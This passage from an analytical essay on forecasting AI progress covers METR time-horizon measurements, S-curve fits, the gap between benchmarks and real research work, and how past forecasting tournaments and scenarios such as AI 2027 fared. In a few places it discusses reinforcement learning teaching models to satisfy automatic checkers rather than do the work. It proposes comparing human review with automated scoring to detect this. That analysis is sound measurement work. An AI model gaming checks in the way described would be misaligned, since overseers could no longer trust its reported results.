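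Many of the measurements also share a source, with 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record coming from METR's time-horizon tests. An error in those tests could affect all 52 results, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent measurements. The ECI draws on a wider range of benchmarks, and Costa's sample does not include every result, but the two best-known trends still depend on the methods of two organisations.

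Costa also examined how well researchers can connect an old benchmark to its replacement, as any long-running index must. He compared six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, a one-point difference between models on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. After he converted the scores to the scale implied by the ECI's S-shaped formula, the ratio was 0.98, so differences on the two tests were almost equal.

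That is mildly reassuring for the ECI, but the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.79 and 1.16. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, so the ratio doesn't have to be exactly 1, but the relationship must be a straight line on the converted scale. Six models are too few to test that well. Costa estimates that even detecting a 10% departure from a ratio of 1 would take about 23 models with scores on both tests. Benchmark makers could provide these scores by running a wide range of old and new models on each replacement before they retire the original.

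## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability in human working time, so a forecaster can ask when AI will complete tasks that take a person a day or a month. ECI points have no such everyday meaning, and few people could say what a model with 160 points can do that a model with 150 cannot.

### From human working times to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

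METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the attempts. METR next fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$p(t)=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.86 would succeed on about 97% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real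 models.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

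A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

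### How a change of slope moves the date

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The doubling time depends somewhat on the tasks and much more on the period (95% confidence intervals in brackets, where METR gives them):

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
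| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised tasks made the recent trend steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For the period since 2019, both columns use the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not retest.

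If a model has a horizon of $h$ today and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the wait for a horizon of $H$ is

$$\text{months}=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

A horizon of one hour must double about 7.4 times to reach 167 hours. That takes 52 months at seven months per doubling and 30 months at four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so the horizon would reach 167 hours in June 2029 if it doubled every seven months, in August 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in December 2026 if it doubled every 89 days.

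An error in the starting point matters much less. If the model's true horizon were half an hour instead of an hour, the wait would grow by one doubling, or four to seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 2.3 doublings, or nine months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the length of tasks that AI can complete grew about threefold a year until around the arrival of reasoning models, and about tenfold a year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend without anticipating large-scale RL would therefore have put the arrival of one-month tasks almost two years later than a forecaster who extended the newer trend.

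### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR can estimate a horizon well only if the agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on harder ones. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. The larger set of tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but that set also soon became too easy to measure the next models well.

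*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals over 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 had twice the estimated horizon of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. With intervals this wide, nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated that much or the model had succeeded on a few long tasks by luck.

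The measurements of how long people take are also weaker for long tasks. The revised test has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them. The other times are estimates. Timing five people on a single one-month task would take 835 hours, a third of the total for all the human attempts in the original research. In May METR added a version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours, which is at that limit.

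METR responded on 20 November 2026 with new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023.

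Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. Forecasters can fit a line to the number of successes on checkable tasks, but they can't calculate a doubling time from a few grades by human judges.

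### A curve that levels off

The start of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential does. They used the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. When they fitted a single S-curve, the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025.

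They then divided progress into two technologies. The base model includes pretraining and the kinds of post-training that do not teach reasoning. The other technology is reasoning, which developers train largely with RL. Ge and colleagues assumed that the two multiply each other:

$$h(d)=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $h(d)$ is the horizon of a model released on date $d$. The base ability $b$ and the reasoning ability $r$ each follow an S-curve over time, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are fitted constants. For a model without reasoning, $r$ is zero. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several such curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing until it passes the last inflection point, then levels off. Growth can therefore look exponential for years, as a new technology takes over each time an old one slows.

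The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then began to level off. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the same data could support very different forecasts, not to make a firm one. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

The evidence that a single S-curve fits better than METR's exponential is weak. The S-curve's typical error was about five minutes, compared with 18 for the exponential, but this comparison measures errors in minutes, while METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring in minutes makes the result depend almost entirely on the latest models. When squared, an 18-minute error on a three-hour horizon (10%) counts 36 times as much as a three-minute error on a three-minute horizon (100%). The errors for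 both curves also come from the same data used to fit them. METR also objects that data from the rising part of an S-curve barely constrain its ceiling, which is also a problem with early data from an RL run.

Later models have passed the ceiling of the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which here is around June 2025. Models from that time had horizons of roughly 95 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, which was not in the sample, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, although the interval around that estimate extended below the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

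The two-part model is harder to rule out because it was meant to follow METR's long-run exponential line until the summer. That line would have reached roughly four to six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had much higher estimates months earlier, so the predictions of both models were probably too low. From July onward, the two-part curve could rise less than fourfold because both technologies had already reached half their maximum, which puts its ceiling below about 24 hours. Todd has estimated, by converting scores on Anthropic's capability index, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate doesn't come from a direct test, but it agrees with METR's November finding that growth continues.

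Ge and colleagues allowed for a new breakthrough that would restart growth, but did not try to predict one. OpenAI's pretraining gains of 2026 came more than a year after base progress slows down in Ge and colleagues' model. If those gains count as a breakthrough, the general account of staggered technologies could be right even though growth did not level off when they expected. But then a forecaster could not use the account to date the next slowdown without also knowing what researchers will discover.

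### Messy work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that benchmark horizons may be growing exponentially but argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

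Naam compared these figures with horizons predicted from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The predictions were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one, or roughly nine and six hours. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of tasks. Fitting METR's curve through each month's two figures, with each group placed at its middle length on a logarithmic scale, gives a rough check on Naam's claim:

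| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam is right about the 80% horizon, which at this pace would take about a year and a half to double. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly more slowly than METR's benchmark trend since 2023. So whether real work is falling far behind the benchmark depends on the success rate one chooses. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. The mix of tasks may also have changed, if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved.

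The two horizons could separate like this if some real assignments fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request or missing information. Suppose 15% of assignments fail at any length, and success on the rest falls with length as it did in March. Those failures would make the 50% horizon about 30% shorter and the 80% horizon 75% shorter. If 20% of assignments failed this way, the agent could never exceed 80% success, even on one-minute tasks. Better models would then complete many more long tasks, but the 80% horizon would hardly move until someone fixed the causes of those failures.

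METR's earlier work explains much of the difference in level. Its human times come from people who are new to the code, and in a test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the companies' estimates refer to experienced insiders, this difference in familiarity alone would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI to between two- and sevenfold. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference from this effect. METR has also said that it expects horizons on economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A gap of this size is therefore consistent with its results, though not with the common reading of the chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can take over.

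### Whether RL on checkable tasks would produce the gap

Every task in METR's original test is scored automatically, so developers can use RL to improve performance on that kind of task directly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, emphasises other differences from real-world tasks that METR had listed: none of the test's tasks involve working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the longer tasks are cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning projects, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training its coding models. Only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably.

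If RL causes the gap, benchmark horizons should have grown faster than ability on messy work since 2024. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in their original data on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. They found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. This is weak evidence about RL because the data ended in early 2025, when large-scale RL was new, and even the messiest tasks used automatic scoring.

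OpenAI's breakdown by type of work also doesn't fit the explanation well. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also lists 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication is harder to check automatically than code, so if only checkability mattered, the order should be closer to the reverse. The types of work may also differ in length and difficulty, which could hide an effect of RL.

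RL on checkable tasks therefore probably contributes to the gap, but unfamiliar code and unclear requests could produce much of it without RL. METR has found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of scoring it automatically. Repeating that comparison on successive models would help separate the causes. If RL mainly teaches models to satisfy the checker, a growing share of the work that passes the automatic tests should fail human review. If that share stays the same or falls, the skills are carrying over, and the benchmark trend is a better guide to when AI can do messier work.

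## How past forecasts turned out

People have also forecast AI progress in tournaments, surveys and published scenarios. Most of the forecasts that can now be checked underestimated that progress. RL made progress faster than older trends implied, but it can't explain all of the errors, because forecasters had been underestimating language models for years before developers used RL on a large scale.

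### Misses from before reasoning models

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a series of contests to predict scores on benchmarks, including MATH, a collection of competition math problems. Forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was so high that the forecasters had given it very little probability.

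*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, made the largest errors. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning results fell within their stated ranges about as often as predicted. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

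RL can't explain the 2022 miss, because the first reasoning models came out two years later. *Language models surprised us* also concludes that researchers, superforecasters and most other people were surprised by the progress of 2022 and 2023. But forecasters sometimes overestimated progress. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median forecast for 2023 was 76.3%, and the result was 69.6%.

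### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear and biological risk, and few specialised in AI. Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

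The answers to 38 of the 172 questions have since become known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
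| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

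RL probably explains little of the forecast error on MMLU and QuALITY, which test knowledge and comprehension that models gain largely from pretraining. The best MATH score rose from 69.6% in 2023, before reasoning models, to 94.8% by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). RL could account for some of that 25-point gain, but not for the rise before it. RL is a much better explanation for the olympiad result, which came about ten months after the first reasoning model. Forecasters in 2022 had no record of large-scale RL on language models to extrapolate from.

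The forecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes removed and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so overall accuracy was a poor guide to whose AI forecasts to trust.

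Superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test and solve interview-level programming problems, among other things. The institute found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

### A survey of 421 people

Forecasters knew about reasoning models by late 2024, but earlier forecasts were made without that knowledge. In 2023, Jessica Taylor predicted that models in 2025 would probably still fail at simple word puzzles, such as writing a 20-word sequence with particular repetitions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marks this prediction as wrong and attributes the mistake to underestimating progress, "especially from reasoning models".

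Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks:

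| Benchmark | Best score at the start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | no change listed | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | no change listed | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

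On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a set of human experts. The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Of the other median forecasts, two were too low and one was too high.

OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open, which made the survey easier for people who answered later. On FrontierMath, o3 accounted for 22 of the 38.7 points gained over the whole period, so someone who answered after the announcement had to predict a rise of about 17 points instead of 39. The published median combines answers from before and after the announcement, so it probably overstates how well people could have foreseen the size of RL's effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the later starting point makes the forecast look worse. Measured from o3's score of 71.7%, the forecast of 88% implied a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was nine.

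Some respondents took RL into account, arguing that software tasks suited reasoning models and that developers were training hard for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI finds those arguments broadly correct and is slightly puzzled that the score did not come closer to 90%. When Epoch ran many models on the benchmark, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of them, but no single model reliably solved that many.

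The explanations for the 20-point miss on Cybench have less to do with RL. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but did not extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these might draw attention to their models' ability to attack computer systems.

The results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score covers five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had tested some newer models. Epoch AI first listed the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about six points to almost 13.

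Respondents predicted AI's wider effects less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI. But even threefold annual growth, the highest rate that many people mentioned, would have raised revenue from the correct December baseline of about $6.4 billion to only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from that baseline. At that rate, it takes about five months to grow from $16 billion to $30.4 billion.

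The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many correctly doubted that models would help experts invent new threats, but did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with basic training, which was enough for the higher rating. Respondents overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when it was about 0.6%.

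Ajeya Cotra came third, and her forecasts fit the general pattern. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that they were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026.

### A formula fitted to older models

A statistical forecast from February 2025 shows what happens when a method leaves out RL altogether. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark. Their "one-step" methods predict the score $y$ directly from an input $x$, which is either the release date or the logarithm of pretraining compute:

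$$y=\sigma(ax+b)$$

The "two-step" methods first predict a general measure of ability $z$, then convert it into a score:

$$z=cx+d,\qquad y=\sigma(ez+f)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the ECI, and the other letters except $z$ are fitted constants. The researchers tried two measures for $z$. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

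They ran a backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks. After dividing the models into four groups by release date, they fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points:

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
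|---|---:|---:|
| None (one-step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both two-step methods forecast better from release date than from compute, probably because release date reflects better training methods as well as larger budgets. The researchers used the Elo method for their real forecasts because almost every leading model had a rating. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest was weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

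Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model. With their simple agent software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public software for the same model reached 62.2%. Their forecasts for January 2026 can be compared with the AI Digest medians and the scores at the end of 2025:

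| Benchmark | Formula, simple agent | Formula, best agents | AI Digest median | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula and the survey made nearly the same errors on the first two benchmarks. On Cybench, the formula extended the trend and was still 16 points too low, which casts doubt on the idea that people's forecasts were wrong mainly because they failed to extend it. Ability in cybersecurity must have grown faster than the earlier data implied. RL is a plausible cause, since programs can check whether an attack worked and practice in programming helps with cybersecurity.

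The people predicted RE-Bench results much better than the formula did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the formula used results from agents that METR had done little to optimise. The formula's central estimate for reaching the experts' score of 1 was December 2026, about a year too late. The actual date was within the 95% interval, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

The researchers had warned that they fitted the formula almost entirely to models from before o1, and that training models to reason might make progress faster than they predicted. That happened on two of the three benchmarks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, even though developers were openly training for it. The formula let scores approach 100%, but performance levelled off before that. Leaving out RL therefore didn't push every forecast in the same direction, and Ho and colleagues'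 backtest of a general capability index was only slightly low.

### Forecasts made after the speed-up

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions covering the 18 months to October 2026. He had made many of his own predictions after joining LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, in August 2025, when reasoning models were almost a year old.

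| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
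| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

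Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Ord and You had also expected a slowdown. On the ECI, someone who in August 2025 assumed 11.9 points a year, halfway between the rates before and after the 2024 acceleration, would have been about five points too low by the end of 2026. By the rule of thumb that Naam used, five points is roughly one doubling of the time horizon. RL contributed to this kind of error, since the forecasters knew about RL but did not know how long its effect would continue.

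The second reason is that Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will therefore predict scores that are far too low once a benchmark begins to climb. This mistake is not specific to RL, but RL makes it worse by moving scores through that stage faster. Todd writes that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

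The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with million-dollar prizes. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new ideas. RL directly trains models to answer questions with known solutions, but it may not be the main reason the gap closed so quickly. Pachocki links OpenAI's breakthroughs on open problems to a model with much lower pretraining loss.

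The date of Todd's review also affects the results. If a model passes a December 2026 forecast in April, the forecast is already known to be too low, but nobody can know that it was too high until December. A review done in October will therefore contain a larger share of underestimates than one done after December. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers may prove too high, but it was still unresolved. Correcting for the timing would not remove misses as large as 94% against 32%.

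### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

Forecasting a score is simpler than forecasting when AI will take over a whole kind of work. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how AI might automate AI research and then improve itself rapidly. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates several times.

The group considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but many readers took it as the central estimate. The median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, was later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* put Daniel Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and other members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

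At the end of December 2025, the group published later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with AI able to program autonomously in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Some of that delay came from comparing a new median date with the scenario's mode, or most likely date. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved less, from 2028 to "around 2030", because events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

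The project graded its early predictions and found that overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace and revenue at 80% of the predicted level, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts. But AI's speedup of programmers' work was only 17% of what the scenario had described. Benchmarks and data centres had come closer to the forecast than practical usefulness had. Revenue later rose above the prediction.

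Three months after the delay, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Their main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's revised test and several new models had shown a faster trend, so he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

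A simple calculation separates the effects of these two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the slower rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate. Of the 25-month difference, about 19 months come from the new doubling time and six from the lower requirement. The median from the group's more complicated model moved by about a year and a half. RL probably contributed to this revision, because agentic coding is one of the skills developers train most heavily with RL.

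By August the group had come to doubt the time horizon measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added one method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and another based on revenue, and their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

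Forecasts changed much more after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected faster progress than the rest of the group, had previously given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

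The group calculated that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, close to $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$, based on METR's doubled pace and the 80% share METR attributed to AI. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model.

They then tried several ways of forecasting from the new evidence:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
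|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI increases their output | Mid-2028 |

The four dates are close together, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent. If nostalgebraist is right that part of Anthropic's acceleration was a late, one-time gain from RL, the November revision went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks people should have made much of the change months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already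 said about their internal progress.

### Which forecasters and questions did best

Superforecasters underestimated AI in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and Todd's comparison. Hadshar noted in 2023 that their strong record came mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, and that there was little evidence it would extend to technical subjects. People who followed AI closely usually did better, but many of them had always expected rapid progress, so they would have looked skilled when progress sped up even if they were only lucky. In the AI Digest survey, which partly tests this explanation, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

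The most accurate forecasts concerned scores on existing benchmarks about a year ahead. For forecasts that were too low, the error can also be expressed as time:

| Forecast | How much earlier the result came |
|---|---|
| AI Digest median for revenue at the end of 2025 | About 5 months |
| A 3-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | About 8 months |
| Pimpale and colleagues' central date for expert level on RE-Bench | About 1 year |
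| Todd's forecast of near-perfect FrontierMath scores in 2030 | More than 3 years |
| AI researchers' median date for solving a famous open maths problem | About 28 years, if the September 2026 solution is confirmed |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a forecast for next year can't be decades too late. But long-range forecasters also had to guess whether success on tests would lead to original work, and they had no trend to extend for that question.

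The choice of questions in forecasting tournaments may make AI progress look faster. Organisers prefer benchmarks on which models still do badly, because almost all forecasters would agree about a test that models have nearly solved. They also prefer well-known benchmarks, which developers are most likely to train for. Tournaments seldom include work that is expensive to judge, such as designing a useful evaluation, so a good record on benchmark questions is weak evidence that someone can predict when AI will do such work.

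The date of a forecast also matters. The final Metaculus median for the best MATH score by January 2025 was 95%, and the actual result was 94.8%. But the question had been open since December 2021, and forecasters could change their answers as new models appeared, so their final accuracy is no evidence that anyone had foreseen reasoning models three years earlier.

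## Whether capabilities arrive suddenly or gradually

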